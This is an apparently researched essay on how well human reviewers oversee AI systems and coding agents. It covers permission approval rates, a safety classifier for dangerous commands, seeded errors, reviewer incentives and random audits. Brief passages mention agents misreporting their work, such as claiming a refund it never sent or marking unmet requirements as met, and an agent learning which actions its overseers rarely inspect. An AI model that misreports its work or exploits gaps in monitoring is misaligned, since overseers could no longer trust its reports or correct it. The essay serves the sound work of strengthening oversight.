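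Other features of the study should have made the testers do better than people would at work. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. In ordinary use, a destructive command may look much like a routine one, and its danger may depend on facts that the request doesn't show, such as whether a database is live.

Anthropic also reports how many dangerous commands the classifier and the developers stopped, but not how many harmless ones they refused. A checker that refused everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. Excessive refusal probably doesn't explain the classifier's lead, since it blocked only 0.4% of employees' harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests. With a gap of 75 percentage points, the classifier would probably still lead in a fairer test. But the developers' catch rate of 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often they would stop a command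 that threatened their own work.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. It acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex. That doesn't follow from the rate alone, as the earlier example of two stages with a 99% approval rate showed.

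Two users who see the same commands can have the same approval rate even if one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10, plus 290 harmless but unwanted commands, while a careless user might approve all 10 and refuse 300 harmless ones. Both would approve 97% of commands. The approval rate would be more informative if dangerous commands were common. If 5% of commands were dangerous, a user who refused only 3% of all commands would have to be approving at least two-fifths of the dangerous ones.

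A similar problem arises in law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether a reviewer's decision was biased without knowing the right decision. People disagree about the right decision on some matters that the Act asks reviewers to watch for, such as fairness in hiring. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias. Seeded errors avoid this problem where the right answer is clear, so the tester study is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

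By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. This shows that many users read what the agent proposes and are willing to refuse it, so a general habit of clicking "yes" can't explain the 97%. They may look harder at plans because a plan describes in ordinary language what they are about to get, and they know what they wanted. Rejections are also common enough that reading a plan is often worthwhile.

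Users may reject plans more often than commands because a safe plan can still be the wrong approach, and rejecting it may simply be a way of asking for changes. If about 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changes, users could be judging both correctly, so the difference doesn't mean that they should reject more commands. It suggests that people engage more with plans, but we can't tell from it whether they catch more of the faults in them.

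The 97% also leaves out requests that users have arranged not to see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command or used a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Choosing not to see requests lowers the catch rate more than inattention does, because users can't stop a command they are never shown.

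### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Reviewing finished code should involve reading it, which takes longer than approving a command. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people review coding agents' work less carefully as they gain experience of it. They used public GitHub records of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Their sample contained 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents over about seven months in 2025.

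The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths, from earliest to latest.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose most between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Between the first and second halves, it rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest didn't change. Even in the last tenth, most reviews didn't approve the code.

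Yu and colleagues think that habituation, meaning less scrutiny after repeated good experiences, fits the data better than justified trust. They particularly emphasize that comments fell by 22%, and that they tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that if reviewers had only learned that the code was good, they would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely.

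This argument is weaker than it looks because people have less to say about code they approve. If approvals never came with comments and other reviews drew as many as before, the rise in approvals alone would lower the average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. The same calculation gives 14.9 words per review, against an observed 13.5. The assumption is extreme, since some approvals surely do come with comments, but the calculation shows that comments could fall by about a fifth without anyone reading less carefully. Better code would also draw fewer comments because it has fewer faults.

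The comparison with human-written code is more useful. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of people's pull requests in the same projects, and 728 reviewers appeared in both sets. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and people's code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten percentage points higher, so reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient about everything. However, the work may have changed. For example, if teams gave agents more of the simple tasks, the remaining human-written code would have been harder to approve. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, but size is only a rough measure of difficulty. The comparison also didn't follow individual reviewers, because only 26 had enough data.

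Nobody measured whether the agents' code had improved, though all four main agents received updates that year. Yu and colleagues found that approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, but both increase together for every reviewer, which makes their effects hard to separate. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, about nine to ten points. That could mean the reviewers had changed, or that all three agents had improved.

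The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. The researchers suspect that requests waited longer in a queue and that people then spent less time reading them, but the records contain only the total time. Experienced reviewers approved more of the agents' code, but the researchers didn't know how many faults it contained, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers caught a smaller share of them.

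### Checking without finding the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) knew where the faults were. They asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

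Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from people who did nothing. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
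| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop in attempts came between the first two steps, where 23 attempts involved only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed a defect but didn't see what it meant.

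Some developers rely on automatic tests in the same way at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, partly because agents' code is difficult to review. The paper concludes that developers aim for efficient oversight instead of perfect oversight. That is often sensible, but developers can still miss an error when the tests don't cover the requirement that the agent got wrong.

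None of the four effects explains Dissanayake and colleagues' result well. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so errors weren't rare, and six tasks involve far fewer decisions than a long run of permission requests. Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In the last three tasks, their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap, so participants may have improved partly because they knew the researchers had hidden something.

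Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents didn't help.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the code had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This would be important if it held up, since a good agent produces long runs of correct work. But the 11 attempts came from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

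The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, heart rates and typing to look for signs of poor oversight. Eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable signs. Participants who fixed a defect spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it) and spent a larger share of that time not typing. Pauses may show that someone is thinking. The extra time is harder to interpret, because fixing a defect itself takes time.

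### Rejecting advice without stopping discrimination

A reviewer can also disagree with an AI often and still fail to correct it. In an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

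The applicants were real people who had already done a test. "Job applicants" had added up numbers for five minutes, and "borrowers" had decided how much of a sum of money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done more sums or returned more money. One group of professionals decided without AI. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told each group with an AI which kind it had, including that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

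The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

But participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, which in each country included favoring applicants of their own nationality.

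These reviewers rejected a lot of advice, but their rejections didn't remove the AI's bias. An organisation that measures oversight by how often people override a system might see a similarly high rate and conclude that its staff were paying close attention, even though the AI's bias remained.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people can recognise discrimination, because the researchers told participants about it. They then paid participants for choosing applicants who performed well. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment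 supports that conclusion for reviewers whose instructions and pay give them no reason to act on unfairness, but reviewers with a duty to prevent it might behave differently.

### Reviewers who caught a faulty score

Evidence from a child-welfare service is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score based on the county's records. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether the workers could tell when a score was wrong. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

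The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They were doing their ordinary jobs, with real families involved, so the result doesn't have the main weakness of Anthropic's tester study.

The study has other limitations. Workers overrode wrong scores more often, but that doesn't mean they caught most of them. The corrected score was only an estimate of risk, so the researchers could show that the displayed score differed from what the tool should have produced, but not which children were in danger. The study also covers only one county, where workers had other information about each case. They had heard the caller's account, which the tool didn't use, and could look at the family's history, so a score that didn't fit what they knew would have seemed odd.

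Radiologists in the MASAI trial were in a similar position because they could see the mammogram themselves. They often overruled the software's highest risk scores.

### Conditions that predict attention

Of the conditions that affect reviewers' attention, the best supported is how often they meet an error. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found this effect in experiments that varied how often targets appeared, and it also appeared in radiologists. This favours sending reviewers a small queue with many errors over a large one with few. It also means that a more reliable AI will tend to lower the share of errors its reviewers catch.

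The number of requests a person has already answered probably also affects attention, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic compared different testers and the clinicians' reminders came up in visits that may have differed in other ways. The catch rate was only 17% early in Anthropic's sessions, which suggests that shorter sessions would not solve most of the problem.

Reviewers seem to do better when they know something the AI doesn't, or can judge its work without relying on its own account. The child-welfare workers knew the caller's story, and advanced programmers could work out which requirement to test. People who asked the agent to check its own code had no such advantage. This pattern is less certain than the effect of rarity because it comes from comparing very different studies. But it would explain why some reviewers correct an AI while others, who seem to check just as much,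 don't.

Telling reviewers about their recent mistakes may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved after they saw their results, though practice and suspicion of a trap could also explain this. Reviewers who never hear about their misses have no reason to change how they check, and they can feel confident even when they miss errors. Participants' confidence ratings averaged above 4 out of 5 for the defects they fixed and about 4 for those they missed, so asking reviewers whether they are confident is a poor way to find out whether they are catching errors.

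A coding agent's permission requests are close to the worst case by these measures. Dangerous commands are rare, and requests arrive by the dozen. The reviewer may barely understand the shell code and seldom hears about mistakes.

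## Keeping review effective and auditing what no one reviews

Catch rates in the studies above ranged from about 5% for software testers late in a session to 70% for radiologists during their ordinary work, so an organisation has to measure its own. It also has to check some of the decisions that skip review, because the catch rate covers only the decisions that people review.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

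Seeded errors, such as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, let an organisation measure its catch rate. Suppose the service in the running example plants 100 seeded errors in its review queue over several weeks, and reviewers stop 80 of them. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. That interval is narrow enough to set a threshold, which would lie between 0.57% and 0.70%. But each reviewer would see too few seeded errors to be judged individually. If ten reviewers saw ten each, someone who caught eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

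The service must keep a seeded error from taking effect even if a reviewer approves it. It should also count the correct decisions that reviewers stop, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes planting errors by altering a correct AI output or reusing a past AI error that someone corrected. Past errors look natural because they are real, but they leave out the errors that nobody noticed. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and only 50% of the real ones, the service will set its threshold at about 0.6% when it should be 1%.

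In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial remedy. People first evaluate some past cases with plenty of time and resources, which may turn up errors that everyone missed the first time. The organisation then measures how many of the errors its reviewers catch at their normal workload.

### Threat images at airports

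Seeded errors are routine in airport security. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports insert pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and that many countries require it. Airports use the results to identify officers who miss too many threats. They also hope that officers will detect more real threats if they see threats more often.

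That hope has some basis, since people miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Adding threat images may therefore increase both detections and false alarms.

The same idea might help the service after it adopts the better AI, when only eight of the 1,000 decisions in the queue are wrong. Adding 100 seeded errors a day would make about 10% of the queue wrong. If reviewers behaved like the volunteers who searched for tools, they would miss about 16% of the real errors instead of 30%, and catch about one more each day. That would save about $1,100 a day, while the extra reviews would cost $500 and preparing the errors would add to that cost. The gain could be smaller or absent. If the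 effect is real, a service that plants errors for a month and then stops will overestimate its later catch rate if it relies on that month's results.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that threat images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. In an office, reviewers might recognise a seeded error by a customer number that doesn't exist. They would then catch nearly every seeded error without being any better at finding real ones.

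The danger with seeded errors is that reviewers can recognise them before checking them. Yin and colleagues argue that this does less harm where finding the error is most of the work. A proofreader who realises that a mistake was planted, for example, has already read the text closely enough to find it. The organisation can test for the problem by having someone slowly reread a sample of approved cases. If reviewers caught nearly all the seeded errors but the rereading finds many real ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy.

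### Load limits, rotation and required reasons

Reid and colleagues recommend capping each person's review load over a given period, with different limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The limit is based on how many cases people can review well, whereas the capacity-based thresholds discussed earlier are based on how many they can finish. Reid and colleagues do not report testing these limits.

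No single limit is likely to suit every job. Radar operators missed more signals as their watch went on, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that performance in reading mammograms mostly improved with time on the task. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, while a radar signal soon disappears. The readers may also care more about the outcome than laboratory volunteers do. A permission request also stays open until someone answers it, so a limit based on radar watches could be a poor guide for people supervising agents. It would be better to plot the catch rate for seeded errors against the number of cases each reviewer has already handled that day, to see where the rate falls.

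A review can still be worth its cost after the catch rate falls. In the running example's queue, where 8% of decisions are wrong, a $5 review pays for itself until the catch rate drops to about 6%. But if a rested colleague could take the case, a load limit makes sense well before then.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work. They also suggest treating a missed seeded error as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Their position paper bases its case for these measures on earlier automation research and contains no new experiments.

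Unassisted work is also meant to preserve the skills that reviewers need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a model of how much of it is necessary. In the model, people gain skill from working on cases where the AI fails and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work through this share of cases themselves:

forgetting rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

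If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, the share is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. For radiology, the paper concludes that people would need to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI, which would remove most of the benefit of triage.

That conclusion assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. In the paper's example, the 91% falls to about 17% if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as working on a failure. The required share still rises as the AI improves, but only from 15% to 17%. Before reserving most of its cases for people, an organisation would want to know how much its staff learn from checking correct answers.

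Mitchell and colleagues propose having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, to make them think before they approve something. For high-stakes moments, they also propose asking reviewers a question such as what evidence would change their minds. They cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance on AI.

In both large breast-screening studies, radiologists looked at an image before the software displayed its marks or alerts, which is close to the first proposal. The results were good, but each arrangement also had other parts, so it is unknown how much this order contributed.

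### Showing people an agent's work

Better displays might help reviewers more than rules about how to review. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this at Microsoft Research in three studies with 12 people each. The participants worked for a large technology company and supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays a record of its actions.

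In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive.

The second study compared three summaries of completed tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. If an organisation requires reasons before approval, a reviewer who has missed an error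 could give the same kind of reason.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
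| Average time when participants spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that they rejected with the original interface. The time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only a little more certain.

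Faster review would still be useful, because reviewers could handle more cases in the same time. But misplaced confidence can do harm that the study didn't measure, because a confident reviewer probably won't ask a colleague about a case, as an unsure one might.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. The ticks therefore gave people a verdict that came indirectly from the system under review, whereas the display that helped at first in Jain and colleagues' study showed evidence without a verdict.

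### Paying people to look for rare errors

Reviewers may also stop checking because it isn't worth their effort. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and always finds an error if there is one. If the only reward is a bonus for each error caught, and 1% of cases are wrong, the reviewer has to check 100 cases on average to earn one bonus, so the bonus must exceed $100 to make checking worthwhile. If 0.01% of cases are wrong, it must exceed $10,000.

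Under this scheme the employer still pays about $1 per check on average, because it pays the larger bonus less often. But a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day would wait about 100 days for each $10,000 bonus, and few people would accept that. The employer also has to know which errors the reviewer corrected.

Often the employer can find out only whether the final decision was right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied the resulting problem, which they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Yin and colleagues generalise their result with a model in which the AI is wrong with probability p and the reviewer catches a share q of its errors. The final decision is then right with probability

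1 − p × (1 − q)

Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct final decision. A reviewer who does nothing earns R whenever the AI is right. Raising q from zero to 100% increases the reviewer's expected pay by only p × R, so if checking costs $1, R must exceed $1/p. The minimum reward is again $100 or $10,000, but the employer now has to pay it for almost every case.

Triage makes this problem much smaller, because errors are more common in the review queue:

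| | Share of cases wrong | Minimum reward per correct decision | Approximate cost per day | Loss if nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 1% | $100 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 8% | $12.50 | $12,500 | $80,000 |
| Riskiest 1,000, better AI | 0.8% | $125 | $125,000 | $8,000 |

The last row shows the paradox, in which motivating people to check the AI's work costs ten times as much when the AI makes a tenth as many errors.

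According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research, companies might reasonably respond by delaying a better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses is more useful to an organisation than one that is equally reliable everywhere, because people know where to look. A good risk score also shows people where to look. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related result by Guan and others that the machine that is most accurate alone may not give the best results with a person.

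The paradox depends on what the employer can do. In Yin and colleagues' model, payments can't be negative, so the employer can't fine a reviewer for a missed error. More elaborate rewards for accuracy don't avoid the problem in the model, though the minimum payment may grow much more slowly. However, the proof assumes one payment rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows that 0.01% of cases are wrong could offer a single bonus for a batch of 10,000 with no errors. An unchecked batch would be free of errors about 37% of the time, so a bonus of about $16,000, or $1.60 a case, would make checking worth the reviewer's effort. But the employer would have to learn of any error in the batch, which is often impossible.

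Seeded errors are a more practical solution. If 5% of cases contain one and the reviewer earns a bonus for each one caught, the bonus only has to exceed $20, which costs the employer about $1 a case however rarely the AI fails. Test questions with known answers don't give the reviewer the same reason to check, because the AI usually gets them right and the reviewer can pass by agreeing with it. The reviewer must also be unable to tell in advance which cases contain a seeded error, because the bonus gives them no reason to check a case they know doesn't have one.

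In Yin and colleagues' simulations, paying for seeded errors cut the budget needed for an equally precise statistical estimate by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. The simulated reviewers responded to pay as the model assumed. The method also did better than the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded less strongly, but the researchers didn't test it on people.

Real reviewers care about more than bonuses. Some of the child-welfare workers who overrode faulty scores were presumably careful for the sake of the children. The paradox is probably most serious when reviewers are paid per case, because checking a case properly means earning less per hour.

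### What review records leave out

A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan. This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In triage, the threshold determines which decisions a reviewer checks, and the organisation may use the results of those checks to set the next threshold.

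Suppose 15 of the running example's 20 unreviewed errors are among 500 daily decisions about a new product, all scored as safe. Reviewing those 500 decisions would cost $2,500 and prevent $15,000 of losses. But the review records contain no examples from the new product, so the service can't learn from them that 3% of these decisions are wrong. If the service counts unreviewed decisions as correct, the next version of the score may rate the product as even safer.

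Records of reviewed cases can mislead too, because an approval may mean only that the reviewer missed the error. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who train an agent on such approvals may teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They also worry that an agent could learn which actions its overseers are unlikely to inspect.

A random audit addresses both problems, because every unreviewed decision has some chance of selection, selection does not depend on the score, and the agent cannot predict which decisions people will check. If the service audited 200 of the 9,000 decisions each day, it would check about 6,000 in a month. About 333 of these would concern the new product, and they would include about ten errors, compared with three among all the others. The month's audit would cost $30,000, but reviewing the new product's decisions from then on would gain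 $12,500 a day.

### How many clean audits it takes

If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen decisions is

(1 − r)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After n audits with no errors, the service can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. It needs about 600 error-free audits to confirm a rate below the running example's 0.5% threshold, and about 30,000 to confirm a rate below one in 10,000.

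An audit that finds an error can still confirm a low rate, but it has to be larger:

| Errors found | Audits needed to confirm a rate below 0.5% | Audits needed to confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 78,000 |

The true error rate among the running example's unreviewed decisions is about 0.22%, well below the threshold, but an audit of 600 would still find at least one error about three times in four. The service should therefore plan a larger audit and choose its size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, it will too often approve an error rate that is too high.

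At $5 each, 600 audits cost $3,000 and 30,000 cost $150,000. At 200 a day, 30,000 audits would take 150 days. If the AI changes in that time, as the auto mode classifier did within eight months of its launch, the earlier audits become weaker evidence.

A person should review each of the riskiest decisions, such as deleting the $1,000,000 database, because no realistic audit is large enough to show that the error rate is acceptable. Confirming a rate below the 0.0005% threshold for that deletion would take about 600,000 audits without finding an error.

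### Choosing which decisions to audit

The threshold can be too high even when the average error rate is below 0.5%. Suppose ten of the 20 errors are among the 1,000 decisions just below the threshold, and the other ten are among the remaining 8,000. The average is still 0.22%, but 1% of the decisions near the threshold are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $5,000 and prevent $10,000 of losses, so the service should lower its threshold.

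A random sample of 600 would include only about 67 decisions from the group near the threshold, probably too few to reveal this. The service could instead audit 300 from each group, but it would have to weight the results, because each audited decision near the threshold represents about three decisions and each of the others represents about 27. If the audit found three errors near the threshold and none elsewhere, the weighted estimate would be ten errors a day, while the unweighted estimate would be 45.

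Even this audit reveals little about the decisions rated safest. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 rules out only error rates above about 1%, and a 1% rate would mean 80 errors a day. This group includes the errors the AI makes with high confidence, so the service can't audit only the decisions near the threshold.

Yin and colleagues derive a rule for estimating an overall average as precisely as possible. Applied to an audit, it means sampling each decision in proportion to the square root of its chance of error. Decisions near the threshold are eight times as likely to be wrong here as the others, so the service should sample them at about 2.8 times the rate. In an audit of 600 decisions, that means about 157 from near the threshold and 443 from the rest. Auditing 300 from each group is better for deciding where to put the threshold.

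The rule also relies on the risk estimates that the audit is supposed to test. If the service never audits decisions that score close to zero, no weighting can reveal the errors among them, so every decision needs some chance of being audited.

### When the auditors miss errors

Auditors can miss errors for the same reasons as reviewers. If they catch a share d of the errors in the decisions they audit, n audits that find no errors show only that the error rate is below about 3/(n × d). Confirming a rate below 0.5% takes 600 such audits if auditors catch every error, 1,200 if they catch 50% and 6,000 if they catch 10%.

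Auditors' work is also especially difficult because only about one in 450 of the unreviewed decisions is wrong. The service should therefore plant errors among the audited cases too. If the auditors catch 80 of 100 planted errors, a cautious service would assume a catch rate of 71%, the bottom of the confidence interval, and require about 845 clean audits.

False alarms can instead make the error rate look too high. If auditors wrongly report an error in 1% of correct decisions, 600 audits will produce about six false reports and find only one or two real errors. A second person should therefore check every error an auditor reports.

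When an audit does find errors, Yin and colleagues' estimator divides the number found by the catch rate, so ten errors found at a catch rate of 50% become an estimated 20. This works if the missed errors occur in the same kinds of case as those found, but some errors may not be visible in the file the auditor reads. If an agent reports sending a refund that it never sent, an auditor who reads only the report will find nothing wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw logs of its actions, which should reveal that kind of error.

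Other errors can be found only with information from outside the organisation's records. For example, an applicant may know that a decision used the wrong income figure even though everything in the file looks consistent. The organisation can find some of these errors by comparing complaints with its list of unreviewed decisions, much as screening programmes use cancer registries to find cancers that their readers missed.
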